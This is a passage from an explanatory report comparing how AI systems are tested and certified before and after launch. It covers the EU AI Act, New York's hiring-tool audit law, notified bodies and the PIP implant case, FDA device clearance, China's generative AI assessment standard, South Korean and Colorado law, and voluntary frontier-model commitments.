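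Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. A toy maker, for instance, can do this when standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. The new text confirms that adding a high-risk AI component does not remove this option, but the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. There are none yet, so manufacturers cannot yet use the option for products with such a component.

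A product can also appear on both lists. Software that reads patients' emotions from their faces to help diagnose depression would be both a medical device and a listed biometric use. Under the amended article, such software goes through the medical device procedure. Manufacturers may get further relief in 2027. The Commission has until 2 August of that year to specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not apply.

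The three systems compare as follows:

| | CV-screening tool | Stadium face recognition | Stroke-detection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII), until suitable standards exist | Medical device procedure with AI requirements added |
| Who examines the evidence | Provider | Notified body | Notified body for medical devices |
| Result | Declaration | Certificate, then declaration | Certificate, then one declaration for both laws |
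| Entry in the AI database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### When the AI Office is responsible

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole supervision of two groups of systems. In the first group, the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The second group consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing these systems before launch if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires a third-party assessment.

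Few systems will meet both conditions, because biometric systems are the only listed use that can require third-party assessment, and the first group excludes AI in Annex I products. The provision would cover the stadium system if its provider had also developed the general-purpose model inside it. It would not cover a CV tool that a large AI company builds on its own model. The AI Office would supervise that tool after launch, but the company would still declare conformity itself.

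For the few systems it covers, this is the closest the Act comes to premarket approval, because a public authority, the Commission, is responsible for deciding before sale whether a system complies. But the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and which the provider pays directly. The main difference from the ordinary procedure is that the Commission can immediately take the work away from a notified body that does it badly.

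### Standards, and what to do without them

A harmonised standard is meant to spare providers from working out what words such as "appropriate" require. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one, a committee of experts drafts it, and the public can comment. The Commission then checks the result against the law. Providers gain the presumption of conformity only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

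For the AI Act, two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have worked through a joint committee since June 2021. The Commission's first formal request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the committee missed. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. It also said it was concerned about the delay but had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

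The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication by the end of that month. The legally important step was its citation in the Official Journal in October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as applicable from 14 October. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

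A provider that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management system meets Article 17, but not that its tool is accurate, robust or fair. A company with excellent procedures for approving test results could still have chosen a poor test.

Existing international standards may not fill the gap. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because it differs fundamentally from the Act in its purpose and its concept of risk. Under the Act, risk means harm to people, whereas a company's risk management may be mostly about threats to the company. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse many of its procedures but can't use the certificate to prove that it complies with the Act.

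Where no harmonised standard exists, the duty still applies and the provider has to justify its own method. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions the provider adopted and a list of any other standards it used. For the CV tool's accuracy, the provider could define "appropriate" as the tool missing no more qualified applicants than recruiters do at their normal speed. It would report both miss rates, describe how it measured them and explain why it chose this comparison.

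The explanation matters most, because an authority can accept the arithmetic but reject the benchmark, for example because the recruiters were working unusually fast. The provider should also use the committee's drafts and the Commission's guidelines where they exist, note the version and date, and compare its method with the final standard once the Commission cites it. Following a draft doesn't create a presumption of conformity, but it makes the provider less likely to need changes later.

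Manufacturers of AI products might also have to follow two sets of standards, one for the product and another for its AI. The amended Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that cover both. These would build on the separate standards, but the committee has yet to finish most of the AI standards, so manufacturers should not count on having the combined ones by August 2028.

### Product-safety law and fundamental rights

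Critics argue that product-safety law suits measurable hazards, such as a weak ladder, much better than fundamental rights. People disagree about whether a hiring tool that shortlists fewer women has treated them unfairly. Courts usually settle these disputes by weighing the reasons for a practice against its effects in a particular case, but a technical standard has to set one rule in advance for every employer.

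The European Commission (2025) has conceded that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Under its checklist for reviewing standards, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. A standards committee can meet these requirements for the strength of a ladder if the law specifies the load it must bear. But the committee cannot write a precise test for "appropriate" accuracy or an acceptable level of bias without interpreting the law.

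Critics also object to standards committees making that interpretation. In the earlier comparison of fairness measures, equal selection rates put twice as many people from group B on the shortlist as calibrated scores did, so a committee that wrote one of these measures into a standard would be deciding who gets interviews. The Commission describes standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity and says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

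The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. The evidence is weak on both sides. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, which is why the complaint asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission also has no official statistics, and the committee's rules forbid participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. In its decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, but two days later it published a request for more openness, *Commission asked to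 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Defenders of the system can point out that safety standards have always contained value choices. A ladder standard, for example, sets how much risk of a fall is acceptable in exchange for a lighter and cheaper ladder. Groups that represent the public also take part. The consumer body ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and an association for small businesses leads the working group that hosted it. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these are small sums for following many committees over several years.

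A provider that follows a standard can still be challenged. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. Equality bodies can obtain the provider's documentation through the supervising authority. Discrimination law still applies, so an employer that uses a certified or self-declared tool can lose in court. However, these checks mostly work after the harm has begun, and the case for testing before launch is that the harm is difficult to repair by then.

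The best reply is that without a standard, somebody still has to choose the fairness measure and the pass mark, and for a hiring tool that person works for the provider. The choice is recorded in a file that the public cannot read, and a competitor may choose differently. A published standard, even one from an unbalanced committee, at least gives courts, journalists and equality bodies a single text to examine. Once the Commission has cited a standard, it must disclose the text on request, because the EU's highest court has held that cited standards form part of EU law.

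This reply justifies a common rule, but not leaving its most contested parts to a private committee. Engineers are well placed to specify how to sample applicants, calculate an interval or run a paired test. But whether to compare selection rates or error rates, and how large a gap to tolerate, are political questions. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. After consulting equality bodies and employers in public, the Commission could use that power to set the measure and the threshold for hiring tools, and leave the measurement methods to CEN and CENELEC.

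## Choosing who does the testing

Even if the law sets the fairness measure and the threshold, someone still has to run the test. The provider can do it, as with hiring tools in the EU. It can also pay an independent auditor, or a public authority can use its own staff. For a CV-screening tool, the options compare roughly as follows:

| | Provider | Paid independent auditor | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
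| Knowledge | Knows the design and its past faults | Knows test methods and rival products | Knows the law, but often lacks technical staff |
| Access | Everything except the rented language model and employers' records | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Incentive | Wants to sell the tool | Wants the client to hire it again | Wants to avoid a scandal, and gains little from a quick approval |
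| Capacity | Grows with the business | Grows with demand, if enough people have the skills | Limited by its budget |
| Liability | Answers for the tool and for a false declaration | Depends on the contract and national law | Often hard to sue |

A law can divide the testing among several parties. The provider could run the tests, since it has to repeat them for each new version, while an auditor reruns a sample and the authority checks the auditor. The auditor is in the most awkward position because the company it examines usually pays it. New York City has relied on auditors paid this way for more than three years.

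### What New York's audit covers

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor need only calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then work out the impact ratios. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

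The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and those are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists metrics that don't reflect how employers use the tools among the main weaknesses of the published audits.

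The auditor normally has to use data from real hiring. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If there is still too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Auditors are not allowed to infer anyone's sex or ethnicity.

An auditor must be impartial, must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

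The employer must then post a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use a tool, and tell them which qualities the tool assesses. It does not have to act on a bad result, although discrimination law still applies. The provider has no duties under the law, mainly because most providers are outside the city's jurisdiction.

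### Few published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues found 18 audits among 391 employers, mostly through a search in autumn 2023. In that search, 155 students spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking as a job-seeker might. They also found 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

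The law was only a few months old, and the sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the result may not hold for all employers. But Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found only 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

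One likely reason is that employers have discretion over whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases its shortlist 40% on the tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on education needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool with weights of 30%, 35% and 35% doesn't need one, even though the score may still decide who gets an interview.

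The researchers contacted employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and another said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Many of these answers may be correct, but outsiders can't check them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The auditors among them had great difficulty getting data from employers and providers, and there was wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386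 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter audit laws, and some of the researchers had taken part in the city's public consultation, so their account needs some caution. But it does fit employers' incentives. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the people suing. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not establish why.

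### What a published audit can miss

Missing data can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 108 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 27%, a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants leave the question blank. If half of them are men, and the tool selects 35 of those men but only 15 of the women, the true rates are 31% and 24.6%. The ratio falls to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data in this way and found that tools could often be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

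Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, this exclusion removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Leaving out a ratio based on a few people is reasonable, but the same small groups then go unexamined every year unless someone pools the data.

The most serious omission is that the audit does not have to establish validity, meaning whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, and would do very well in the audit. Legislators could close this gap by also requiring the miss-rate test described earlier.

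### Enforcement, and where the law stands now

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

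The department depended mostly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that it received only two in the period. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

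Before the review came out, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she described an "education-first approach" and said the rules aimed to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants. Her account explains the weak enforcement fairly well, and is a good argument against passing a testing law without paying for inspectors who can understand the tests. The department later accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

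The law remains in force, and the department's web page on the tools still directs employers to the original rules and guidance. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. However, the department must divide its attention among hiring tools, pricing, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

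The City Council is also considering a bill to set up an AI oversight office inside the department. The office could investigate complaints and recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. A New York City Council law, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how such tools affect employees. Under both measures, employers would still decide whether they need an audit. Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit, and will require only notices from October 2027, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

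### How the EU designates assessors

The EU controls much more tightly who may assess a system. A firm that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to its country's notifying authority, the public body that designates and supervises assessors. It usually submits a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming that it is competent to do this kind of work. Before the firm can issue certificates under the Act, the state must also designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited, and two months if it relied on other evidence.

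Article 31 of the Act prohibits a notified body from helping to design, sell or use the systems it assesses, and from offering consultancy that would compromise its independence. The body must also have qualified staff and liability insurance. The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation if it no longer meets the requirements. New York auditors face no comparable check before or after they start work.

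Designation takes time, and the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that member states were late in preparing for it. The Commission's public database, NANDO, lists each body once its designation is notified, along with the law and types of system the designation covers.

The number of bodies with the right code and free staff is more useful to a provider than the total number. If five bodies could each assess 12 biometric systems a year, they would take two and a half years to clear a queue of 150. A provider that waited until autumn 2027 to apply could miss the December start date even if its system met the requirements.

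### The PIP case and the problem of payment

A notified body depends on fees from the companies it assesses, and can lose business to a less demanding competitor. The best-known warning against relying on this kind of assessment is the case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of women.

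PIP went into liquidation, so patients sought compensation from the notified body. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

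The national courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, after years of conflicting judgments, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A legislator who counts on liability to keep assessors careful should therefore specify in the law what duty they owe and who can sue.

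The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act requires periodic audits, but not unannounced ones. For software, an unannounced check could be quite cheap. The notified body could obtain the version customers are using, compare its digital fingerprint with that of the approved version, and rerun some of the tests.

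PIP deceived its assessor, so the case doesn't prove that fees made TÜV Rheinland lenient. Better evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

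The researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is unclear. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a hiring tool. The same arrangement would still be practical for AI. Providers could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the authority could choose an auditor from an approved list and repeat one in ten audits.

### Who selects the tests

An honest auditor can still give a misleading picture if the provider chooses what to test. Buscemi and colleagues warn that a provider that influences this choice can make an assessment look favourable by leaving things out, without misreporting anything.

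New York's rules let an employer limit an audit to a particular region or period as long as the summary explains why, so an employer could choose the data that gives the best result. Suppose a biased tool has a 30% chance of passing on any one quarter's data. An employer that looks at four quarters and submits the best one could publish only correct figures and still have a 76% chance of passing (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming that the quarters are independent.

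In Buscemi and colleagues' sandbox software, the technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can require a minimum set. The test report lists the selected tests, so the authority can see which available ones the tester left out. Buscemi and colleagues accept that this exposes the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

A stronger rule would require the tester to file a plan with the authority, naming the tests, data and pass marks, before seeing any results. The final record would then list each item as passed, failed, inconclusive or not tested, with reasons, and would include any abandoned runs. For the CV tool, a hospital that receives many scanned applications could see an entry such as "scanned applications: not tested, no samples available" and know to ask for more evidence before buying.

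### What access the auditor needs

New York's rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Those choices largely determine which faults an audit can find.

An auditor who sees only outputs can still run paired tests, which compare results for inputs that differ in only one characteristic. These tests need little cooperation from the provider and protect its trade secrets. They can reveal unequal treatment but usually not its cause, and the auditor has to take the provider's word that customers use the version tested.

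Data on real applicants lets the auditor calculate impact ratios, see how many people have no recorded demographic group, and compare employers that use different settings. An auditor who also has the training data can check whether it contains the test cases and whether it includes decisions by past recruiters who rejected people with career breaks.

Access to the model's parameters and intermediate calculations helps the auditor explain a result. The auditor can trace which parts of a CV influence the score and search systematically for small changes that reverse a decision. An auditor testing a frontier model might also retrain it slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. A provider that rents its language model from a supplier can't offer this access unless the supplier agrees.

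Earlier test reports, customer complaints and records of changes can show what the provider knew. They might reveal, for example, that staff had noticed the penalty for career breaks six months before launch. Documents are weak evidence on their own, because they may describe a system that differs from the one on sale. But an auditor who examines only the system may miss what documents would reveal, as invoices might have done at PIP.

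Wide access raises fair concerns about confidentiality. Auditors can reduce the risk by working inside the provider's own systems, with permissions limited to what each person needs, instead of taking material away. Buscemi and colleagues add a log that reveals later alterations, so an authority can check that nobody changed the results between the test and the report. Their current version covers only part of the process.

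For most hiring tools, the law could guarantee the auditor access to outputs, applicant data and documents, and also to the model's internals if a test shows a gap the provider can't explain. If the provider refuses access, the auditor should record the refusal and withhold a pass on any requirement it couldn't check.

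## Comparing the EU procedure with rules elsewhere

In the EU, most providers of hiring tools decide for themselves whether a tool is ready for sale, but a public authority makes that decision for medical software in the United States and for chatbots in China. Such rules differ in six ways: what triggers the duty to test, who tests, which requirements they test against, who decides whether the system can launch, what becomes public and what happens when the system changes. Even an auditor with full access achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings, so it also matters whether a rule is a law, a bill that a legislature has yet to pass, or a promise that a company can break without a penalty. At the federal level in the United States, the rules for frontier models are still bills and promises.

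### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, a company usually needs a decision from the FDA before it can sell software for diagnosing or treating patients. The route to that decision depends mainly on the device's risk. For the riskiest devices, such as those that keep patients alive, the company needs premarket approval and must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

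Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that its device is at least as safe and effective. The predicate doesn't have to use AI.

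A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. In February 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Viz.ai for ContaCT, software that looks for a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The evidence included a study of 300 past scans. Makers of similar stroke software could then use ContaCT as their predicate.

The FDA's public list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Radiology accounts for 76% of the list, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). When the list stood at 1,247 devices, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195, or 96%, that had come through the 510(k) pathway.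 Very few AI devices have therefore gone through premarket approval, the procedure people usually have in mind when they propose "an FDA for AI".

The public evidence behind these decisions is often limited. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% did not report their ages. The FDA may have seen more than it published. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity". But a hospital that reads only the summary can't tell whether the company tested the software on patients like its own.

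*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled products had undergone little or no clinical evaluation. The figures don't measure harm to patients, because a recall may involve only a software correction, but they suggest that testing before launch missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

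The US system of clearing medical devices by their similarity to earlier ones would be a poor model for regulating hiring tools. When Congress created it in 1976, manufacturers could compare new devices with ones already on sale, even though the FDA had never reviewed those. Under a hiring law that copied this, regulators would compare new tools with old ones that nobody had tested for bias. Standards can also slip, because each new device may be slightly worse than the one it is compared with.

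US rules on changes are stricter than the EU's. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised the change in a change control plan.

### China's numerical pass marks

Regulations that China adopted in 2023 require providers of some generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The requirement covers services for the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people, such as chatbots. It would not normally apply to a CV tool that only employers use.

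Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the technical standards as supporting documents that add practical detail to the regulations. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Standards with this prefix are only recommendations, but they become obligations in practice when the regulator relies on them, as Tech Jack Solutions explains. The translation by a Georgetown University research centre, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), gives these minimum samples and pass marks:

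| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
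| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Nine of these concern discrimination, and others concern privacy, trade secrets and serious factual errors. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The assessment therefore partly tests whether a system complies with censorship, but other countries could use the same method with a different list of risks.

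Some of the method is worth borrowing. A provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything, because such a model fails the last test in the table. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones. Providers must also update their question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a fixed set of questions.

The pass marks are less demanding than they look. A model that gives 910 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes a 90% mark, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.2% to 92.8%, so its true rate could be below 90%. The model would need to score about 92% for the whole interval to be above the pass mark.

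A model can also get a high overall score while failing completely on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on age discrimination, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but require larger samples.

Providers build their own question banks, so they can influence how hard the test is. The regulator provides some check on this. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that officials were themselves putting batches of questions to companies' models. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but applicants and users do not see the test results. After an important model update, the provider must organise another in-house assessment.

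CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei also helped write the standard, though it names every organisation involved in the drafting.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates only high-impact AI, high-performance AI and the transparency of generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). High-impact AI resembles the EU's high-risk class and includes systems that evaluate job applicants. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both high-impact and high-performance must meet both sets of requirements.

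The provider of the CV tool must decide whether the tool is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its conclusion. If the tool is high-impact, the provider must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. The provider need only make an effort to assess the effect on fundamental rights before launch. The Act doesn't require outside certification or a minimum score.

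South Korea requires developers of high-performance models to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. AlgeriaTech reports a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Korean officials described these duties as a world first, although the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

Parliament approved the Act's first amendment in December 2025. According to MLex, it mainly provided a legal basis for new government initiatives and left the disputed rules and penalties unchanged. The government also promised a grace period of at least one year, which Yoo (2026) says covers both fact-finding investigations and fines. AlgeriaTech says the ministry can still investigate and order a company to suspend a dangerous service. Both accounts may be right, because the ministry can keep its legal powers while choosing not to use them.

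As of December 2026, the duties apply but the ministry is not yet imposing fines. It could start on 22 January 2027 or extend the grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), which is unlikely to worry a large AI company as much as an order to suspend its service.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 but dropped most of its testing duties before they took effect. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

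Under Colorado's original AI Act, an employer using the CV tool would have had to assess the tool's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops these assessments and a general duty to take reasonable care. Companies must instead document their systems, keep records and inform people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

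Colorado's replacement law also divides liability between developer and deployer by fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Under the old rule, each could be liable for the whole loss. A developer is now liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

Colorado may start enforcing its law only some time after it takes effect, because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that the state could not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI would file only once the state had finished its detailed rules. Rejected job applicants in Colorado should eventually learn that software influenced the decision, but neither the employer nor the provider has to test that software for bias.

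### What the law already requires for frontier models

The EU has the most detailed law for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

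Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign the safety part agree to send the AI Office a report on their model's risks and usually to bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office does not approve the model before release. It can later demand information, test the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

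California's SB 53 also leaves the release decision to the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

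Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. They will also start up to a month before the standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first.

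Under the Accord, the company chooses and pays its auditors, who report to a committee of its own board. Employers in New York also choose and pay their auditors, but they must at least publish a summary of the audit.

Government testing is voluntary too. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. In August, the government reviewed a wider framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before public release.

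A developer can learn a lot from these institutes, which employ specialists and may have access to classified information about threats. But neither institute has the legal power to make a developer submit to a test or to block the release of a model that does badly in one.

### Three proposals in Congress

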